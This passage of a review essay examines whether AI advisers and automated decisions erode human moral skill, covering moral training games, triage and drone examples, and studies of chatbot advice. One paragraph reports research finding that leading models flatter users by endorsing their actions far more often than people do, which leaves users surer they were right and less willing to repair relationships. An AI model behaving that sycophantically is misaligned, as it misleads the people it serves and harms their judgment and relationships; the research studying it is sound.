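| As a moral guide | 21.3% |

One student had 75 points of Good when deciding about the boss, and noticed that sparing him would bring the total "so close to a hundred". Another, with the reversed labels, thought that stealing was probably wrong, but saw that it earned Good points and thought, why not? But when the students explained their choices more generally, they gave moral reasons (39.3% of coded remarks) more often than self-interested ones (11.1%). These figures count remarks, not how many people were playing to win. Thwaites (2023), in *Good vs evil*, a Macquarie report on the research, says about 10 per cent of people will do anything to win.

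The objection therefore holds for some players and some designs, but most players seem to apply their ordinary morality in games. A bigger problem for moral training is that players followed the meter mainly when a decision was hard. Hard decisions are the ones that exercise judgment, and players who had come to trust the meter relied on it for part of that judgment.

Comparison with other players carries the same risk. When the decision screen showed what others had chosen, players tended to follow the majority in ambiguous cases. In a related experiment, reported in *The Impact of Social Proof on Moral Decision-Making in Video Games*, researchers manipulated the figures to make different choices look popular. Morality Play recommends such comparisons to start a discussion, but its example, *The Walking Dead*, shows them only after players have chosen, which is probably better for training.

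The *Great Fire* studies measured what people chose in one short game and how they explained their choices. They did not measure players' moral skill before and after the game, or test whether any skill carried over to real life. A later project with Tilburg University planned to add eye-tracking and skin conductance, according to the university's *Moral Video Games Collaboration*. Those measures can show more about how players decide, but not whether they keep any skill after playing.

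### Training for cybersecurity work

The team has also applied its ideas to cybersecurity. *Design of a Serious Game for Cybersecurity Ethics Training* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2022) describes *Prescott & Krueger*, a game for information technology students. The player leads a small security team and must handle emergencies such as an attack that floods an airline's website with traffic. Emails and chat messages keep arriving, and only some matter morally. Staff and time are limited, and colleagues disagree because they give different weight to five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explicability, which means being intelligible and accountable.

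An automated adviser called EthBot first points out which principles are at stake, then gradually stops helping. After a major decision, the player writes a report on the ethical considerations for and against it. This design is a sensible response to the problem with the meters, because players get guidance early on and then have to manage without it.

The designers found the Four Component Model useful for setting learning goals, but they could not build a proper moral toy. They lacked the resources to simulate every kind of security problem realistically, and the more freedom players had, the harder it became to program characters who could comment sensibly on the morality of the players' actions. The designers settled for a mostly scripted office simulation in a 30-minute prototype. Language models have since made such comments much easier to generate, though someone would still have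 to check their quality.

The paper's survey, with 110 usable responses from students, covered who they were and which games they liked. The team used it to help design the game and had not yet evaluated whether the game works. Sadeghi, Richards and colleagues (2023) also did preparatory work in *Modelling the ethical priorities influencing decision-making in cybersecurity contexts*. They found that cultural background was the main influence on which of the five principles people put first, and planned to use such profiles to create AI characters that would expose players to several viewpoints.

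Formosa's February 2026 paper with Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin, which Macquarie University lists as *Developing ethical principle awareness and reasoning in a cybersecurity context*, draws on ripple-down rules, a method of building up knowledge one case at a time. Richards, Dignum and colleagues had proposed the method in *Incremental acquisition of values to deal with cybersecurity ethical dilemmas* for recording cybersecurity dilemmas and the values behind people's choices. Suppose a learner starts with the rule that a company should tell customers about a security flaw at once, then meets a case in which an announcement would help attackers before a repair is ready. She keeps the rule but adds an exception, and has to state which feature of the new case justifies it.

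The method makes people state their reasons, which should help with sensitivity and judgment. But awareness and reasoning, the two abilities in the paper's title, are only part of moral expertise. A learner could improve at both and still say nothing when her manager wants to hide a breach.

### The problem of transfer

Staines and colleagues argue that if the skills a game demands are moral skills, playing it will benefit the player's real-world moral capacities, but they acknowledge that this "requires empirical verification". They don't expect a single game to produce robust expertise, and they think schools or other institutions may have to help. Formosa, Ryan and Staines also note that other researchers have questioned how well games teach compared with other active methods.

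The model does include a mechanism for transfer. To use a skill in a new setting, people have to recognise that the setting resembles the old one, and they are more likely to do so if they can say what they have learned. This is why players are asked to explain their choices. In *The Walking Dead*, for example, the player has to choose quickly which of two people to save, and the survivor later asks why. The mechanism is plausible, but a player who explains a choice well to a fictional survivor may still not notice a real colleague's distress.

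A direct test would give one group of trainees the game and another an ordinary ethics class, then compare some months later how well each group dealt with an ethical problem that nobody had pointed out to them. The designers of *Prescott & Krueger* planned an experiment to measure whether players met the game's learning goals. They expected to need new measures because existing ones focus on a person's character or long-term moral development.

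Moral skills practised in a game are most likely to transfer when the game closely resembles the real task, but such games are expensive. A nurse who no longer does triage would need a detailed simulation of it, with good feedback on the moral side of her choices. The cybersecurity team could not afford that level of detail for a few office emergencies. Even a detailed simulation might lack the moral gravity that Vallor thinks real situations have. A hospital that wanted to rely on a simulation would have to test, while nurses were still doing triage themselves, whether it kept their judgment sharp, because afterwards the hospital would have little real performance to compare.

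## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

### Whether better judgment is a reason to hand decisions over

Neo-Aristotelian ethics, the modern revival of Aristotle's account of virtue, gives a reason to reject Formosa and Ryan's comparison of moral decisions with driving. Aristotle separated production (*poiesis*) from action (*praxis*). Production aims at something outside the producer, such as a chair, whose quality depends little on whether a joiner or a machine made it. The point of an action, by contrast, lies in doing it. Someone who gives to the poor for publicity hands over the same money as a generous person, but he hasn't acted generously and won't become more generous by doing it again.

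On this view, a machine can produce things but cannot act voluntarily in Aristotle's sense, because it has no desires of its own and people set its goals. If it allocated hospital beds better than a nurse does, that would make it a better instrument but not a better moral agent.

The case for letting AI make triage decisions rests on the interests of the patient who needs the bed. For her, triage is partly production, because it yields a ranking that can be right or wrong no matter who made it. Aristotle's distinction between production and action works much better for an apology. If a man has a machine write to the sister he insulted, the letter may be better than any he could write, but she wanted him to think about what he had done.

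In 2021, defenders of the neo-Aristotelian case could still add that no machine reasoned well about morality. That part of their case is now weaker. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar recalls that he too once thought most technical work on machine ethics was a waste of time, but he now considers the best language models probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. By moral reasoning he means recognising and understanding reasons, which he separates from being disposed to act on them. The distinction between producing and acting is unaffected, because it never depended on the quality of the product.

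Formosa could accept the distinction and keep most of his position. He already denies that today's AI systems are agents, and people can hand decisions to machines well or badly. Aristotelians call some outcomes of such choices indirectly voluntary. A man who climbs into the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy motorway, against the maker's advice, doesn't choose to crash, but he is responsible if it does. A hospital that buys a triage system is likewise responsible for the patients the system triages wrongly. However, this leaves fewer people acting. The managers exercised their judgment when they chose the system, but the nurses who work with it may hardly exercise theirs at all.

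The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. A neo-Aristotelian can use a robot vacuum cleaner without moral qualms and will want a human in command of every autonomous weapon. They can also welcome Formosa and Ryan's call to judge machines case by case, since exercising practical wisdom means making that kind of judgment.

### Who makes sure that people still practise

Formosa and Ryan point out that people would still have relationships, culture and virtual worlds in which to practise. *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (Ferdman, 2025) argues that the opportunity to practise is not enough. People develop their abilities in response to what their surroundings encourage them to do, Ferdman argues, and they also need mentors to pass on the know-how and the sense that it is worth having. Learners get neither from mentors if few people around them care about doing something well.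 In that situation, telling individuals to keep in practice amounts to asking them to be "virtuous superheroes", a phrase Ferdman borrows from another philosopher.

She worries about people losing the capacities to know, create, care for others and make an effort, which she regards as part of a flourishing life. She doesn't mind them losing skills such as basket-weaving or even coding. She calls surroundings "capacity-hostile" if they do little to encourage people to use those capacities and discourage them from making up the loss elsewhere.

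Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. Someone who asks it how to settle a quarrel with a friend, and follows its plan, has responded to a prompt instead of working out what to do. Ferdman accepts that this is harmless if the person develops the same capacities in other activities. She worries that one assistant can take over planning, advice and companionship together. It is also always available, which gives the person little reason to ask another friend.

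Ferdman does more to explain how a loss could happen than to show how much has been lost, and her concession about other activities brings her close to Formosa. They differ mainly over who has to act. Formosa and Ryan advise care about what people off-load but don't say who should take that care. Ferdman thinks society owes its members surroundings that develop their capacities, and in the abstract of a talk she describes a political morality that "regulates against" hostile surroundings.

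Institutions also matter to Hovd (2023) in *Tools of war and virtue*, but he begins with a point in Formosa's favour. He rejects what he takes to be Vallor's assumption that soldiers can acquire military virtue only in war. If that were true, he argues, civilians would have no standard for overseeing an army, and few modern soldiers would see enough combat to form virtuous habits. He uses one of Vallor's own examples, Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson's family had denounced racism in segregated Georgia, and he had been a boy scout and active in his church.

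If Hovd is right, Thompson carried moral skills from ordinary life onto the battlefield, and Formosa and Ryan's position depends on something like that happening. But one biography can't show which of Thompson's experiences mattered. Thompson could also see the killing from his helicopter, whereas someone supervising autonomous weapons may see only a summary.

Hovd then argues that people can lose moral skill while their character and habits stay the same, because the institution around them changes. He compares this with basketball, where the tallest stars became less effective when the NBA widened the lane under the basket in 1951 and again in 1964, though they played as well as before. Drones changed the American military in a similar way. They made air strikes cheap and removed the risk to pilots, so the government could carry out far more strikes. Officials defended these by pointing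 out that the United States had targeted enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. They overlooked what so many strikes, and the constant presence of drones overhead, did to the people living below. Hovd therefore expects the loss to appear more among commanders than among operators.

The danger he describes is real, but "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because the commanders faced a problem they had never had the skill to handle. Either way, practising moral skills in the other places Formosa and Ryan suggest wouldn't help much, because a commander could be a considerate father and a thoughtful player of moral games and still never ask how many strikes are too many.

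Formosa's best reply is to make institutions responsible for keeping people in practice, which fits his view that design and regulation decide whether technology builds or erodes human abilities. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the Australian National University's plan for a research project that Lazar directed, suggests keeping enough human-run systems alongside the automated ones to preserve people's competence, and having machines refer a random sample of their decisions to people. The sample should be random because people learn to handle hard cases by handling easy ones, so a machine that passes on only the hard cases leaves them unprepared. But if the machine decides better than people do, some people whose cases are referred will get a worse decision.

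### Whether an adviser can teach

Whether machines that only advise protect people's moral skill depends on how people take the advice. Landes and colleagues distinguish deference, where a person relies on someone's word, from inspiration, where she sees for herself. A man who tells his friend that it is raining invites deference, while pointing at the window lets her see the rain. They want moral advisers to work by inspiration.

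Deference is fine for most facts, but Landes and colleagues give several reasons to avoid it in morality. A person who accepts on authority that she shouldn't steal from a friend knows one rule, but if she understands why, she can deal with cases nobody has told her about. People who let others do their moral thinking also free-ride on the rest of the community, which needs everyone's judgment to catch its mistakes. And virtue takes practice, which people don't get by deferring. They also propose a useful test, asking what happens when the adviser is taken away. Someone who merely followed its advice is no better than before, even if she did the right thing every time.

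By this test, Landes and colleagues reject even some advisers that seem to respect the user, such as a proposed system that bases its recommendations on values the user enters. People rarely doubt their own values, and they may feel that their moral work is done once they have set the machine up. Landes and colleagues prefer a "Socratic" adviser, proposed by the philosophers Lara and Deckers, which asks users for their reasons and points out contradictions, vague terms and claims without evidence.

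This argument has a gap. Landes and colleagues define moral enhancement as improving people's motivation, but Socratic questions mainly exercise judgment. A man may realize that his excuses for not visiting his mother contradict each other and still not visit her.

Ferdman's objection is more practical. Users can already ask a chatbot to question them or to make them less dependent on it, but she expects few to do so. A good mentor also steps back as the learner improves, while an assistant stays available for every decision. Landes and colleagues admit that a Socratic adviser would go against the usual expectation that assistants make life easier. They also note that a user who treats the machine as an authority can take a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak?" as an instruction.

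Formosa can point to EthBot, the adviser in his team's cybersecurity game, which gives less help as the game goes on. But players use EthBot because someone has set them an exercise. A woman who wants to know how to reply to a furious message from her brother may just switch to another chatbot if the first one responds with a series of questions. Lazar thinks AI systems will have to judge when to support people's thinking and when to take over from it, and he suspects most humans can't make that judgment.

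### A nurse with a triage system

An invented case illustrates these disagreements. A nurse in an emergency department uses a system that ranks waiting patients by their symptoms, vital signs and medical history. One evening it puts a man with chest pain in first place and an eighty-year-old woman who has reported "a bit of stomach ache" in ninth.

The nurse still meets the patients, so she can exercise sensitivity. She may notice that the woman looks grey and keeps apologising for being a nuisance, and guess that the woman is playing down her pain. But if the nurse has already seen the number nine on the screen, she has less reason to look closely.

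Judgment suffers most because the system has already weighed the patients against one another. She has to compare them herself only when she suspects a mistake, which she seldom will if the system is good. After two years she may have made a few dozen such comparisons, while a colleague in a hospital without the system has made thousands.

The effect on moral focus is mixed. Before the system arrived, she had to stand up to the man who shouted that he had been waiting for hours, and to the manager who wanted quick cases seen first to protect the waiting-time figures. Now she can point to the ranking, which is probably fairer for patients but gives her less practice in standing firm. She still needs some courage to move the old woman up, because she will have to answer for it if someone she moved down gets worse.

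She still gets most of her practice in moral action, because she has to persuade a frightened woman to let a doctor examine her and tell a father that his daughter must wait. Telling the father may be harder than it was, since she is explaining an order she didn't choose.

Suppose the hospital hides the system's ranking until the nurse has entered her own. She then exercises sensitivity and judgment with every patient, and learns something whenever the two rankings differ. Someone experienced would have to review the differences with her, because the system could be wrong. This takes time, and the hospital probably bought the system to save time.

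### How often people ask chatbots for advice, and what it does to them

Ferdman cites a 2025 report that ranks "organizing my life" and "finding purpose" second and third among the uses of language models, but a ranking doesn't show how common each use is. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a large sample of messages for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. That is nearly 50 million messages a day, out of about 2.5 billion. Neither figure counts moral advice specifically. Someone who asks for help wording a message to an ex-wife may be asking a moral question, but the study could well have counted the request as writing.

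For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Each first read advice from ChatGPT, which argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. Participants' answers tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% believed they would have answered the same way without it. This counts against the idea that a person stays in charge because she makes the final decision, since she may not know how much the advice influenced her.

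In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again.

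Both sides can use this result. The harm came from a style of answer that developers can change, which supports Formosa's claim that design matters. But users preferred the version that made them behave worse, so a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to supply it. This gives some experimental support to Vallor's claim about market forces.

These experiments measured people's answers during or soon after a single session. A tactless friend could temporarily have the same effect without damaging anyone's moral skill. To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to find that people who had relied on a chatbot for months were worse at handling a new conflict on their own.

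### Evidence of lasting loss

The closest study of that kind comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system was introduced and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The doctors were experienced, so a skill built over years seems to have weakened within months. However, the study was observational, and another change in that period could explain part of the fall.

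The endoscopy study offers only an analogy for moral skill. Finding an adenoma is a matter of perception with a fairly clear standard of success, and in that respect it resembles moral sensitivity more than moral judgment. Endoscopists also have few chances to practise outside the clinic, while people deal with hurt feelings and competing duties every day. Ferdman cites the study, along with two other sources, for a list of losses in healthcare that includes declining ethical sensitivity, but the study did not measure anything moral.

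It also doesn't cover people who never had the skill. Natali and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees who always have an AI system's answer available miss the difficult cases they would have learned from. Vallor's argument about the supervisors of automated weapons depends on the same process. Upskilling inhibition would be harder to detect than the fall in Poland, because the trainees have no earlier performance to compare with.

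Researchers on the Australian National University project planned to test moral deskilling directly. Participants would first make moral decisions themselves, share them with an automated system, or leave them entirely to the system. The researchers would then give participants a chance to cheat on a task and see whether those who had left the decisions to the system cheated more. The design is simple and measures real behaviour, which most studies in this area do not. But nearly everyone knows that cheating is wrong, so the test mainly measures moral focus and hardly measures sensitivity or judgment. It would also pick up short-term effects, such as feeling less responsible for a while. The researchers argued in their proposal that the technology was too new and too powerful to wait for a study that followed people over years.

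Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* records a grant of $233,680 for the project, which ran from July 2021 to June 2024, but lists no findings. The resulting work seems to be philosophical. It includes a paper by the project's postdoctoral researcher, Nick Schuster, which Lazar's research group, MINT, announced for the journal *Philosophical Studies*. No results from the cheating experiment appear to have been published. Lazar recalls that Australia's closed borders delayed Schuster's arrival during the pandemic, and that the project was speculative because the AI systems of the time were so bad at anything moral. His group now mostly studies the moral competence of language models.
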